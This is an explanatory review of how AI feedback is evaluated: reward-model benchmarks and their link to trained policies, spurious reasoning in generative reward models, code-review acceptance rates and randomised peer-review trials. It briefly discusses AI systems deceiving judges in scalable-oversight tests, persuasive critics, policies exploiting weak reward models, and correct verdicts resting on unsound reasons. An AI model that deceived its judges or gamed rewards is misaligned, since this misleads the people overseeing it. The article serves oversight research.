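*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measures false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. In the release example, that is 2 of the 74 released outputs, or 2.7%. In the study, people accepted more answers when they saw the model's reasoning or its explanation. False trust was lowest when they saw points both for and against an answer. The measure doesn't count sound answers that people reject, so a reviewer who accepted only one answer, an obviously correct one, would get a perfect score. An evaluator also needs to know how often people reject sound answers and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

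Agreement between reviewers is poor evidence that their decisions are correct. In a tiny trial described in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who read the same AI-written critique of a conference paper rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original ratings were 3, 6, 6 and 8. The four may have agreed more closely because they understood the paper better, or because the critique pulled them towards the same number. In the second case, four reviewers provide little more protection against mistakes than one, because they will all miss any problem the critique leaves out.

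A fair test therefore randomly assigns people to decide with or without the critique and adds up the gains and losses from their decisions. It reports results separately for cases where the critic was right and where it was wrong, and compares them with what would have happened if people had always followed the critic. The results apply only to the kind of critic tested, and a critic trained to convince its readers could do more damage than one that makes honest mistakes. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) proposes scoring an oversight method by how much more it rewards an AI system for telling the truth than for deceiving the judge.

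## Scoring reward models by the models they train

A reward model's feedback goes straight to a training algorithm, so the direct way to judge it is to train a policy with it and see how good that policy becomes. Because this takes a training run for every reward model, developers usually test the reward model's judgments instead. Several research groups have checked how well such tests predict the quality of the trained policy.

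### From preference pairs to a trained policy

A preference pair consists of two answers to the same prompt and a label for the better one, which may come from a person, a program or another model. The standard reward model reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, turns the numbers for two answers into a predicted preference:

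P(answer 1 wins) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

If two answers score 2 and 1, the formula gives the first a 73% chance of winning. Training adjusts the reward model to give high probabilities to the labelled winners. Label accuracy is the share of test pairs on which the trained reward model gives the higher score to the answer people preferred.

One downstream test leaves the policy as it is. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N answers to a question, the reward model picks the one it scores highest, and the evaluator marks that answer. The other test trains the policy to maximise:

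E[r] − λ × KL

Here E[r] is the average score of the policy's answers, KL measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and λ sets the penalty for moving. The evaluator then tests the trained policy on other tasks, without the reward model.

Training is a harsher test of a reward model than best-of-N, because a mistaken score in best-of-N spoils only one choice, while a policy in training learns to write more answers like the one with the mistaken score.

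### What label accuracy predicts

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of whether more accurate reward models train better models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models each picked a better and a worse answer from every set. The researchers trained one copy of the Llama model on each reward model's picks, then put the nine copies on Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares and votes on answers without knowing which models wrote them.

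After 12,190 votes, the policies trained with the nine reward models had ratings from 1172 to 1216. The original policy was rated 1178, so training with four of the reward models did not improve it. The largest reward model, Nemotron-4-340B, produced the lowest-rated policy.

The researchers compared these ratings with scores from PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations), their new benchmark for reward models. Accuracy on individual human preferences predicted the ratings better than the other measures they tried, with a reported overall correlation of 0.77. The correlation was slightly higher, at 0.80, for accuracy in a reward model's weakest categories, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weak area. Scores on RewardBench, the main benchmark at the time, correlated negatively with the ratings.

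Nine reward models are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, and the 95% confidence interval around 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared many measures with the same nine results, which inflates the highest correlation. They trained with direct preference optimisation, which learns from a fixed set of pairs, so the reward models never had to score the policy's new answers as it changed.

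Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) ran both downstream tests in *RewardBench 2*. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with best-of-16 results on seven sets of tasks, including mathematics, programming and factual questions.

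That figure comes from favourable conditions. The 113 reward models varied widely in quality, which makes a correlation easier to find. The researchers also chose a fairly weak model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, to write the answers. They tried stronger models, but so many of the 16 answers were right that the choice between them revealed little about the reward model.

The training test used 17 reward models to train copies of the same Tulu model, which had averaged 54.1 on nine sets of tasks before this training.

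| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Policy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on Tulu, deliberately bad | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, trained on different prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

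The benchmark identified the deliberately bad reward models, which had been trained on flipped preferences. But among the nine sound reward models in the top row, benchmark scores did not predict how well the resulting policies performed. The reward models' scores differed by up to 19 points, while the scores of the policies trained with them differed by up to 1.2, and the best policy came from the reward model with the second-lowest score.

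More surprisingly, the three reward models built on Llama Instruct (bottom row) barely improved the policy, even though they had the highest benchmark scores of all 17 and made the best choices among 16 answers. Tulu and Llama Instruct descend from the same base model, so even a fairly close relationship between the two did not make the training effective. The gap remained when the researchers weakened the penalty for moving away from the starting point, and other accuracy benchmarks, including PPE, did not reveal it either. Malik and colleagues conclude that developers should apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model instead of using that reward model itself.

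The experiment used only one starting policy, so it can't establish how general the effect is. The table reports only the best checkpoint from each set of training runs, so it leaves out any decline after a policy's peak.

### Accurate scores that barely differ

One possible explanation is that label accuracy depends only on which answer a reward model scores higher, while a training algorithm also responds to how much higher. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures the gaps between scores with reward variance, which is the average squared distance between an answer's score and the mean score, taken over the answers the policy is likely to write.

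Suppose a policy is equally likely to write any of four answers to a prompt, and two reward models score them:

| | Worst answer | Third best | Second best | Best answer | Pairs in the right order | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model A | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 6 of 6 | 0.000125 |
| Reward model B | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 4 of 6 | 0.125 |

Reward model A ranks every pair of answers correctly, but its scores are so close together that training barely favors one answer over another. Training with reward model B, which ranks two pairs incorrectly, still moves the policy strongly towards the better half of the answers.

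Razin and colleagues proved that the time a policy needs to improve by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. Model B's variance is 1,000 times model A's, so the minimum training time is ten times as long with A, other things being equal. The proof shows that low variance flattens the objective. The gradient, which the algorithm uses to update the policy, starts small and can't grow quickly because its rate of change is small too.

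A second theorem shows that a policy can learn arbitrarily more slowly from a perfectly accurate reward model than from one that orders almost every pair of answers wrongly. For example, a reward model could rank one excellent answer first and reverse the order of all the others. With 1,000 possible answers, it would order only about 0.2% of pairs correctly, but training would still move the policy towards the excellent answer.

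These results concern speed, and accuracy still matters because a reward model with widely spaced but wrong scores will quickly train the policy toward the wrong answers. The second theorem assumes a simplified policy that stores a separate probability for every possible answer. Razin and colleagues report that experiments with ordinary language models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed with the theory. In some experiments, a policy learned more from an imperfect reward model with high variance than from the true reward.

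Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by a constant greater than 1 raises their variance without adding information, so researchers put scores on a common scale before comparing reward models. Even then, a reward model may give similar scores to the answers the policy usually writes, because its scores differ widely only when they include answers the policy hardly ever writes, such as gibberish. Since the variance depends on which answers the policy writes, the same reward model can have high variance for one policy and low variance for another.

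This might be what went wrong with the reward models built on Llama Instruct. They chose well among the starting policy's answers in the best-of-16 test, so they probably weren't ranking its answers badly when training began. Their scores may have been too close together, or they may have started making mistakes once the policy had changed.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

An evaluator cannot tell from a single number why a reward model prefers an answer, but can check the reasons in a generative reward model's critique. Wang, Wang and colleagues credit early generative systems, including Critique-out-Loud (2024), with making reward models more accurate and easier to inspect.

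More recent comparisons are mixed. On seven test sets, the best small reward model that returned only a number averaged 68.7%, while Wang, Wang and colleagues' small critique-writing model averaged 63.4%. Their 32-billion-parameter version averaged 73.0%, slightly above the 71.8% of a 70-billion-parameter model that didn't write critiques. These systems had different base models and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of writing a critique.

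Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, tested two generative reward models with almost identical label accuracy, Qwen3-14B (a general language model) and RRM-32B (a specialist). They used each to train a copy of Qwen3-8B, the policy. For every prompt, the reward model compared the policy's answer with a fixed answer from another model, and the reward was +1 if the policy's answer won and −1 if it didn't. Rewards rose steadily in both runs. The policy's results on separate tests kept improving with Qwen3-14B but collapsed with RRM-32B.

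The critiques revealed potential problems that the verdicts didn't. In an example from the paper, someone writes that a presentation went terribly. One answer is sympathetic and happens to use bullet points, and the other is cold. A reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic answer, but only because the bullet points make it easier to scan. A policy trained on this verdict might learn to write more lists.

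Spurious correctness is the share of a reward model's correct verdicts that rest on reasons at odds with the reference reasons:

spurious correctness = right verdicts with unsound reasons / all right verdicts

To test whether reward models' critiques name the decisive difference between two answers, Lai and colleagues had Gemini-3-Pro write reference reasons for three existing test sets. HelpSteer3 includes several people's comments on each pair of answers, and Gemini combined these into one account. The other two sets had only labels, so Gemini saw which answer had won and explained why. Gemini then checked each reward model's critique against these reasons, and vague remarks, such as that one answer was "more detailed", failed.

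| Test set | Label accuracy: Qwen3-14B | Label accuracy: RRM-32B | Spurious correctness: Qwen3-14B | Spurious correctness: RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 (as pairs) | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE human preferences | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

The paper multiplies label accuracy by the share of correct verdicts that aren't spurious, and calls the result the fidelity score. It measures how often a model reaches the right verdict for sound reasons. On HelpSteer3, Qwen3-14B scores 44.5% and RRM-32B scores 30.6%, although their label accuracies differ by less than a point.

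### How far the correlation can be trusted

Lai and colleagues then correlated both measures with the average results of the trained policies. The correlations were 0.22 to 0.38 for label accuracy, depending on the test set, and 0.92 to 0.96 for accuracy with sound reasons. Both scores are reference-based, but label accuracy covers only the verdict, while accuracy with sound reasons involves comparing the critique with a reference critique. If the result holds, a reference-based score can predict a downstream effect well, provided it is based on the reasons as well as the verdict.

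The paper doesn't report how many reward models these correlations cover, but the published figures are consistent with seven, RRM-32B and the six in this table. The accuracy figures for those six come from HelpSteer3. The untrained policy averaged 53.9.

| Reward model | Label accuracy | Accuracy with sound reasons | Average result of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9 | 39.5 | 58.1 |
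| Qwen3-8B, trained on verdicts | 72.9 | 40.4 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 73.1 | 47.8 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1 | 44.5 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts | 75.5 | 40.1 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 76.3 | 54.0 | 61.7 |

With seven points, one unusual case can decide a correlation, and RRM-32B is unusual. The correlations imply that its policy averaged about 54.8, well below the other six. Leaving it out changes the picture considerably:

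| Test set | Label accuracy, all seven | Sound reasons, all seven | Label accuracy, without RRM-32B | Sound reasons, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE human preferences | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

Accuracy with sound reasons still does better on every test set, but label accuracy no longer looks useless, and six reward models are too few to establish a difference between 0.81 and 0.90. There is also no good reason to ignore RRM-32B, since it is the kind of failure a developer would want a test to catch. The fair reading is that checking the reasons caught one bad reward model that label accuracy missed. It is much less certain how much this check helps in choosing among ordinary reward models.

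The two 8B models with extra training are better evidence than the correlations. They had the same starting model, data and training algorithm, but one was rewarded for every correct verdict and the other only when its reasons also matched the reference. Their label accuracy on HelpSteer3 differs by 0.2 points, but the second model gives much sounder reasons, and the policy trained with it was 2.1 points better. The measure failed to predict the better policy for the 14B models. Training Qwen3-14B on verdicts alone lowered the share of its verdicts that were correct and had sound reasons by 4.4 points, yet the policy trained with it was 0.3 points better.

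The choice of tests also affects the average result. With the best reward model, the policy's results rose by 13 to 34 points on three tests of open-ended conversation, which rely on model judges. On the other five tests, covering mathematics, science, programming and precise instructions, they fell by 0.4 to 1.4 points. The average therefore mostly reflects model judges' ratings of the policy's answers.

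Another weakness is that Gemini-3-Pro both wrote the reference reasons and judged whether other models agreed with them. It also took the test and came first by a wide margin on HelpSteer3, with a spurious correctness of 5.6%. Some of that lead must come from agreeing with its own explanations. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from other companies, also did well when they reasoned at length, at 11.7% and 12.5%, so the test doesn't only measure resemblance to Gemini. On a sample of 53 critiques, Gemini's judgements of whether the reasons matched agreed closely with those of human annotators (an F1 score of 0.90), but this check didn't cover the references themselves. For the two test sets without human comments, nobody knows whether Gemini's explanations are the reasons people had.

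### Reasons that people gave

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) stayed closer to human reasons by starting from the written explanations that accompany HelpSteer3 preferences. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points, leaving out generic remarks. A reward model lists its five main reasons before giving a verdict, and another model matches them to the human points, using each reason at most once. Rationale consistency is the average share of human points that the reward model recovers.

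In one case, a user wanted adverts of at most 100 characters for an app called Tips. The human reviewer noted that answer A left out the app's name, used hashtags and broke the limit, and that answer B left out the idea of playing in advance. Like the reviewer, OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini preferred B. o3's reasons covered three of the reviewer's four points, while o3-mini's covered none and instead cited B's emoji and clear labels.

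The pattern also appeared in a comparison of 19 models, where o3 and o3-mini had similar label accuracy but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost half that of o3. The paper calls this "deceptive alignment", although its tests measure poor reasons, not intent to deceive. Replacing the model that did the matching hardly changed the scores. The models also ranked in roughly the same order on a separate set of creative-writing examples with different annotators (rank correlation 0.85).

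Even the best models recovered only about 40% of the points people made. Their other reasons may still have been good, because people rarely list every good reason for a preference. The estimated rate of bad reasons depends heavily on the method. Wang, Wang and colleagues compared critiques with human ones on HelpSteer3 and found that 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's right verdicts came with flawed critiques. Lai and colleagues, using references from Gemini-3-Pro, put the same model's spurious correctness at 12.4%. These scores are more useful for comparing reward models under one method than for estimating how often any of them gives bad reasons.

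Training a reward model on verdicts alone can worsen the reasons it gives. In Wang, Liu and colleagues' experiment, it lowered rationale consistency from 0.25 to 0.21, and the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. The model could apparently pick the winner as often as before while checking less. When the researchers multiplied the reward for a right verdict by a score for matching the human reasons, consistency rose to 0.37 and one-sided praise almost disappeared. Rewarding the reasons alone failed because the model began giving verdicts that contradicted its reasons.

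They also trained a policy with each reward model and tested it on Arena Hard v2, where a judge model compares answers. On creative writing, the policy scored 69.1 with the reward model trained on reasons and 62.0 with the one trained on verdicts. On difficult general prompts, the scores were 21.2 and 19.1, with overlapping confidence intervals.

### Training on a few human critiques

Few preference datasets include human critiques, so these methods need a way to use pairs that have only labels. In RM-NLHF, Wang, Wang and colleagues train a helper model on the pairs with human critiques to predict how well a new critique would match a human's. The reward model gets 1 for a right verdict and a bonus if its critique matches the human critique, or if the helper predicts a match. Giving the bonus only on pairs with human critiques worked worse than ignoring the critiques altogether. The helper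 also had to keep learning while the reward model trained, because it became less accurate as the reward model's critiques changed.

The critique bonus raised the small model's average label accuracy on seven test sets from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper gives a higher figure, 64.8%, but that average leaves out one of the seven.) The downstream effects were larger. On a set of programming problems, the base model solved 77.1%:

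| Answers to choose from | Correct, trained on verdicts only | Correct, RM-NLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.3% | 77.0% |
| 4 | 75.8% | 81.0% |
| 8 | 75.0% | 86.0% |

The reward model trained on verdicts chose slightly worse answers as the number of candidates grew, and with eight it did worse than the base model's single answers. The differences on mathematics were much smaller, 67.6% against 66.0% with eight answers. When each reward model was used to train a policy, four judge models preferred the RM-NLHF policy's answers in 52% of comparisons on average and the other policy's in 39%. All four judges favoured the RM-NLHF policy, by margins of 5 to 23 points.

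EnGRICH, published in October 2026, uses human critiques in more detail. Li and colleagues train one helper to list the key points that a good critique of a pair should make, and another to check a critique against that list. The reward model gets 1 for a correct verdict, plus a bonus based on the key-point score described earlier. If all its attempts at a pair give the wrong verdict, it receives the key points it missed or misstated, but not which answer is better, and tries again. The helpers are used only during training.

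The researchers also trained versions of the earlier methods on the same two base models. The figures are average label accuracy on seven test sets.

| Training method | Preference pairs | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Imitating human critiques | 12,000 | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| Rewarding right verdicts only | 60,000 | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| Rationale consistency | 12,000 | 65.9 | 66.6 |
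| RM-NLHF | 60,000 | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 60,000 | 69.2 | 70.3 |

The earlier reference-based methods barely beat verdict-only training or fell slightly behind it. Rationale consistency was at a disadvantage because it needs a human critique for every pair, so it had only a fifth of the data. It still came within a point of verdict-only training on both base models. When Wang, Liu and colleagues compared the two rewards on equal data, with larger base models, rationale consistency scored 4 to 6 points higher on average. RM-NLHF used all 60,000 pairs, so a lack of data doesn't explain its result.

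Imitating human critiques lowered one base model's accuracy by 1.5 points and raised the other's by 2.1, so learning to write critiques as humans do evidently does not ensure human-like judgment.

EnGRICH's advantage depends on more than human critiques. When Li and colleagues stopped training the key-point helper after it had learned from those critiques, the Gemma model's average fell to 66.7, below verdict-only training. The helper had to keep training on ordinary preference labels, with rewards for lists that gave higher scores to critiques with correct verdicts, so the reference lists were partly shaped by outcomes too.

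Finally, the researchers used the Gemma reward models to train a small Qwen policy for 100 steps:

| Reward model | IFEval (precise instructions) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 84.8 | 39.6 | 15.2 |
| Trained on verdicts only | 83.7 | 40.5 | 19.2 |
| Rationale consistency | 83.6 | 40.2 | 18.9 |
| RM-NLHF | 84.1 | 40.4 | 19.7 |
| EnGRICH | 87.1 | 42.8 | 21.4 |

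EnGRICH produced the best policy on all three tests. IFEval is the most informative test because programs check the answers. Every other reward model left the policy slightly worse on IFEval than it was before training. But EnGRICH also had the highest label accuracy, by almost three points, so its policy may have improved because of better verdicts, better reasons or both. Separating the two effects would require reward models with equal label accuracy but different reasons, like the pair of 8B models in *R-Align*, and several training runs with each.

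## Measuring effects on programmers, reviewers and students

A training algorithm uses every score it receives, but people can ignore feedback, misread it or run out of time to act on it. They can also remember it and do better on their own next time. Companies that use AI to review code have some of the best data on what people do with feedback, because their systems record every comment and every later change to the code.

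### Counting addressed comments

To change a shared program, a programmer submits a pull request, a proposed set of edits that others review before it takes effect. An AI reviewer attaches comments to particular lines, and the author edits the code, replies or does nothing. Companies report how many comments the author "addressed", but they don't all define the term the same way.

*BitsAI-CR* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteDance's AI reviewer and counts a comment if the code's author saw it and any line it flagged later changed. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports how often authors respond to OpenAI's reviewer by changing the code. Other companies count comments that end up marked as resolved, or ready-made fixes that authors accept. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi,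 2026) cites a resolution rate from the appliance maker Beko and an acceptance rate from Google. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) gives figures for a system at Meta that writes fixes for reviewers' comments.

| Where | What the company counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, AI comments on code in the Go language | a flagged line later changed | 26.7% |
| ByteDance, human comments | a flagged line later changed | 35–46% |
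| OpenAI, AI comments | the author changed the code in response | 52.7% |
| Beko, AI comments | the comment was resolved | 73.8% |
| Google, reviewers' comments | the author applied an AI-suggested edit | 7.5% |
| Meta, reviewers' comments that called for action | the author accepted an AI-written fix | 10.5% |
| Meta, AI-written fixes shown to authors | the author accepted the fix | 21.2% |

The two Meta rates describe the same system, and the second is twice the first only because it leaves out comments for which the author never saw a fix. So the table doesn't show that Beko's reviewer is nearly three times as useful as ByteDance's. An acceptance rate also leaves out the time that feedback takes from other people. At Meta, showing the fixes to reviewers as well as authors made reviews take longer, until the company hid the fixes from reviewers by default.

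Google's AutoCommenter, which checks code against the company's style guides, also collects opinions on its comments. Code authors and reviewers can give each comment a thumbs up or down, and reviewers can click "Please fix" to insist on a change (Vijayvergiya, Lamblin and colleagues, 2024, *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review*). A "Please fix" click is useful evidence because it shows that a second person judged the comment worth acting on. Thumbs ratings are weaker evidence because most people don't use them. ByteDance found them too sparse to use as more than a supplement.

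### Changed lines and repaired faults

A program can check automatically whether a flagged line has changed, so ByteDance can monitor every comment. Sun, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a change doesn't prove the author was responding to the comment. Nor does it prove that the author fixed the fault. In an example from Alenezi, a function should reject every quantity that isn't positive, but a reviewer notices that it accepts −3. The author then makes four revisions:

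| Revision | What the author does | Flagged line changed? | Rejects −3? | Fault fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reformats the code | yes | no | no |
| 2 | rejects negative numbers but still accepts 0 | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | moves the check to a helper function that gets it right | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | edits the helper, which now accepts 0 again | yes | yes | no |

Counting changed lines makes the fault appear fixed from the first revision onwards. Testing the reviewer's own example gives the wrong result for revisions 2 and 4.

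Alenezi simulated histories like this one for 441 faults. Treating changed lines as fixes marked 72.9% of the still-faulty versions as resolved. Rerunning a few tests for each fault whenever the relevant code changed reduced the figure to between 11% and 13%. The programs were small and artificial, so these figures aren't estimates of the error rate at any real company. Relying on changed lines can also miss real fixes, because an author may fix a fault by editing a different part of the program instead of the flagged line.

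Some flagged lines would have changed without any comment, since programmers are often still working on the code. A no-critique control solves the same problem for revisions. If 15% of the lines flagged at ByteDance would have changed anyway, the comments would account for at most 11.7 of the 26.7 percentage points. A company could measure this base rate by withholding a random share of comments and seeing how often those lines change. Vijayvergiya and colleagues ran AutoCommenter on past reviews to see how many comments it would post, and stored the comments without showing them to anyone. They could have made a rough estimate of the base rate by checking how often programmers later changed those lines.

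### Easy comments and busy authors

ByteDance's rates vary widely with the subject of the comment:

| Subject of the comment | Share of all comments | Flagged line later changed |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling error | 8.0% | 31.5% |
| Use of a missing value | 22.8% | 27.6% |
| Error in the algorithm or business logic | 3.5% | 18.9% |
| Opening for an attack on the database (SQL injection) | 0.08% | 11.5% |
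| Naming of variables | 0.6% | 5.9% |

Programmers acted on spelling comments far more often than on comments about logic, although a logic error usually does more harm. Spelling being easy to fix doesn't fully explain the difference, since renaming a variable is easy too and programmers hardly ever did it. They may have ignored comments about logic because the comments were wrong, because the fix would have taken too long, or because they fixed the problem elsewhere, and the rate doesn't show which. The rate for database comments is much less certain, because the published percentages suggest that it comes from only about 26 comments.

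This matters because ByteDance uses the rate to decide which comments its reviewer makes. If a rule produces comments that are usually correct but that authors rarely act on, the company considers dropping the rule. The rate for Go rose from about 20% to 26.7% over the weeks when the company removed underperforming rules. Some of that rise therefore came from dropping comments that authors rarely acted on, which is an improvement only if those comments weren't worth acting on.

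The rate also depends on who receives the comment. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) examined AI reviewers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. Newcomers to a project addressed 16% of valid comments, while the most experienced contributors addressed 3.3%. A company could raise its rate just by reviewing more code from newcomers.

Trębacz and colleagues propose a better target than the number of addressed comments. They want each comment to maximise:

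P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a comment about a typo is right 95% of the time, saves one minute if it's right, takes one minute to check and wastes another five if it's wrong. Its expected value is 0.95 − 1 − 0.25, a loss of 0.3 minutes. Suppose a security warning is right 40% of the time, saves five hours if it's right, takes 15 minutes to check and also wastes another five if it's wrong. Its expected value is 120 − 15 − 3, a gain of 102 minutes. An author might address nearly every typo comment and fewer than half of the security warnings, even though the warnings are far more valuable.

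OpenAI also uses the rate to check whether its reviewer can still find faults in code written by the same underlying model. Authors change the code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on pull requests written entirely by the company's Codex system, and after 53% of its comments on pull requests written by people. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both. The small gap could mean that the comments on AI-written code are slightly worse, or that people who submit code they didn't write are less able or willing to fix it. The researchers also report that fewer accepted pull requests now need a later bug fix. That is closer to the outcome that matters, but they give no figures or comparison group.

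### GitHub's new records

A change at GitHub in 2026 could make these counts more informative. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026), since August users resolving a comment from Copilot, the company's AI assistant, have been able to choose a reason from a menu: "Addressed", "Won't fix" or "Incorrect". This separates false comments from those the author chose not to act on, which a single resolution rate mixes together. "Won't fix" still covers both trivial comments and important ones that the author has no time for.

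In September, Copilot began resolving its own comments when a later edit deals with them, as GitHub's *Auto-resolution and analysis updates in Copilot code review* (2026) explains. Users have fewer comments to close themselves, and if Copilot judges the edits well, this should measure whether its advice was followed more accurately than counting changed lines does. But Copilot is now judging the effect of its own advice, and if it accepts a partial repair like revision 2 in Alenezi's example, the comment will be recorded as a success. Feedback from the menu may also be skewed, because users have less reason to open it for comments that Copilot has already closed.

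According to the September notice, having several AI agents share a review increased the number of addressed comments per review by 47% for high-severity problems, 31% for medium and 11% for low. Splitting the count by severity is an improvement, because comments about typos can't make up for missed security holes. But the measure is still a count per review rather than a share of comments, so a reviewer that posted twice as many comments could raise it even if authors ignored a larger proportion of them.

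### Better reviews and longer queues

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in July and August 2026, after interviewing 24 others. Of the respondents, 78% thought AI review had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% thought it had made them worse, while 68% said it made them faster and 11% slower. But 56% found it harder to keep up with reviews than before programmers began writing code with AI, and 22% found it easier.

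The researchers compared four measures of AI use with how difficult people found it to keep up: whether they had used AI for reviewing, whether they had seen AI comments on pull requests, and how often they did each. None of the four was associated with less difficulty. People who used AI for reviewing reported more difficulty than those who didn't, but the association was weak (r = 0.16).

This is only an association, and it doesn't show that AI review fails to save time or adds to the load. The interviews suggest that overloaded people turn to AI. One developer built a reviewing agent after realising reviews could fill an eight-hour day. Such people might be even further behind without it. The survey also had few non-users to compare with, since 82% of respondents had used AI for reviewing and almost everyone else had at least seen its comments. Only 9% of the people invited took part,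 all from one company. To find out whether AI review reduces the backlog, the company would have to give it to a random half of its teams and measure how long pull requests wait.

The survey still shows why opinions should be treated with caution as a measure. Both results are self-reports, and the same people can sincerely say both that AI makes each review faster and that they are falling behind, because AI also writes the code they have to review.

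### A randomised trial with peer reviewers

The evidence is stronger for peer review, where Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) ran a large randomised trial, described in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* Each paper submitted to ICLR, a leading AI conference, gets about four reviews from other researchers. For the 2025 conference, the team randomly divided the papers into three equal groups, in which all, half or none of the reviews were eligible for AI feedback. This put 22,467 reviews in the feedback group and 22,364 in the control group.

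An hour after a reviewer submitted an eligible review, a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 privately suggested improvements. It looked for vague criticisms, questions already answered in the paper, and unprofessional remarks. Reviewers could ignore the suggestions. The system sent feedback on 18,946 reviews. It skipped 2,692 that it rated good enough already and 829 for which its suggestions failed automatic quality checks.

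Reviewers updated 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of the control reviews. That 17-point comparison is slightly unfair, because the control group includes reviews that the system would have judged good enough to leave alone. Even if nobody updated any of the 3,521 eligible reviews that received no feedback, the rate for the whole feedback group would be 22.4%, so the effect is at least 13 points. Control reviewers got no message, and a simple reminder to reread the review might have prompted some of the edits. But a reminder can't explain most of them if the researchers' automatic check is accurate, because it found that 89% of the updated reviews used at least one suggestion.

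The evidence that the reviews got better is weaker. Two AI researchers compared the original and updated versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the updated version 89% of the time. But Thakkar and colleagues drew those 100 only from reviews whose writers had taken up more than 60% of the suggestions, and didn't compare them with reviews edited without AI feedback. Updated reviews were also about 80 words longer on average, and the paper cites research showing that people who rate reviews are biased towards long ones. In a fairer test, people would blindly rate final reviews drawn at random from both groups.

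Effects on the discussion that followed were small. Authors' replies were 6% longer and reviewers' responses to them were 5.5% longer, which the researchers take as a sign of engagement, although longer replies aren't always better. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one eligible review and 30.8% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The acceptance rate is also a poor measure of good decisions, because it wouldn't change if better reviews led the conference to accept a hundred strong papers in place of a hundred weak ones.

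People can also rate feedback highly without acting on it. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that authors and reviewers at AAAI-26, another AI conference, rated AI-written reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria. But most reviewers said the AI reviews hadn't changed their evaluation of the submissions.

Feedback has had a measurable but very small effect on how often authors revise their papers. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 31,020 preprints (papers posted online before peer review) to receive AI feedback by email or no feedback. The feedback increased the number of revised versions posted within a month by 12.55%. Because authors rarely revise that soon, this was about one extra revision for every 200 papers. These figures include authors who never opened the email, so the effect on those who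 read the feedback was probably larger.

Wang, Liang and colleagues also looked for a lasting effect. Among authors who had shown little sign of using AI before, the estimated share of AI-written text in abstracts over the next year was 15.0% with the feedback and 14.2% without it. A single email apparently changed some people's habits, but their greater use of AI doesn't show that they learned to write better papers.

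### A better draft or a better writer

Code review is usually meant to improve the code under review, but a teacher rarely needs the student's essay and gives feedback so that the student will write the next one better without it.

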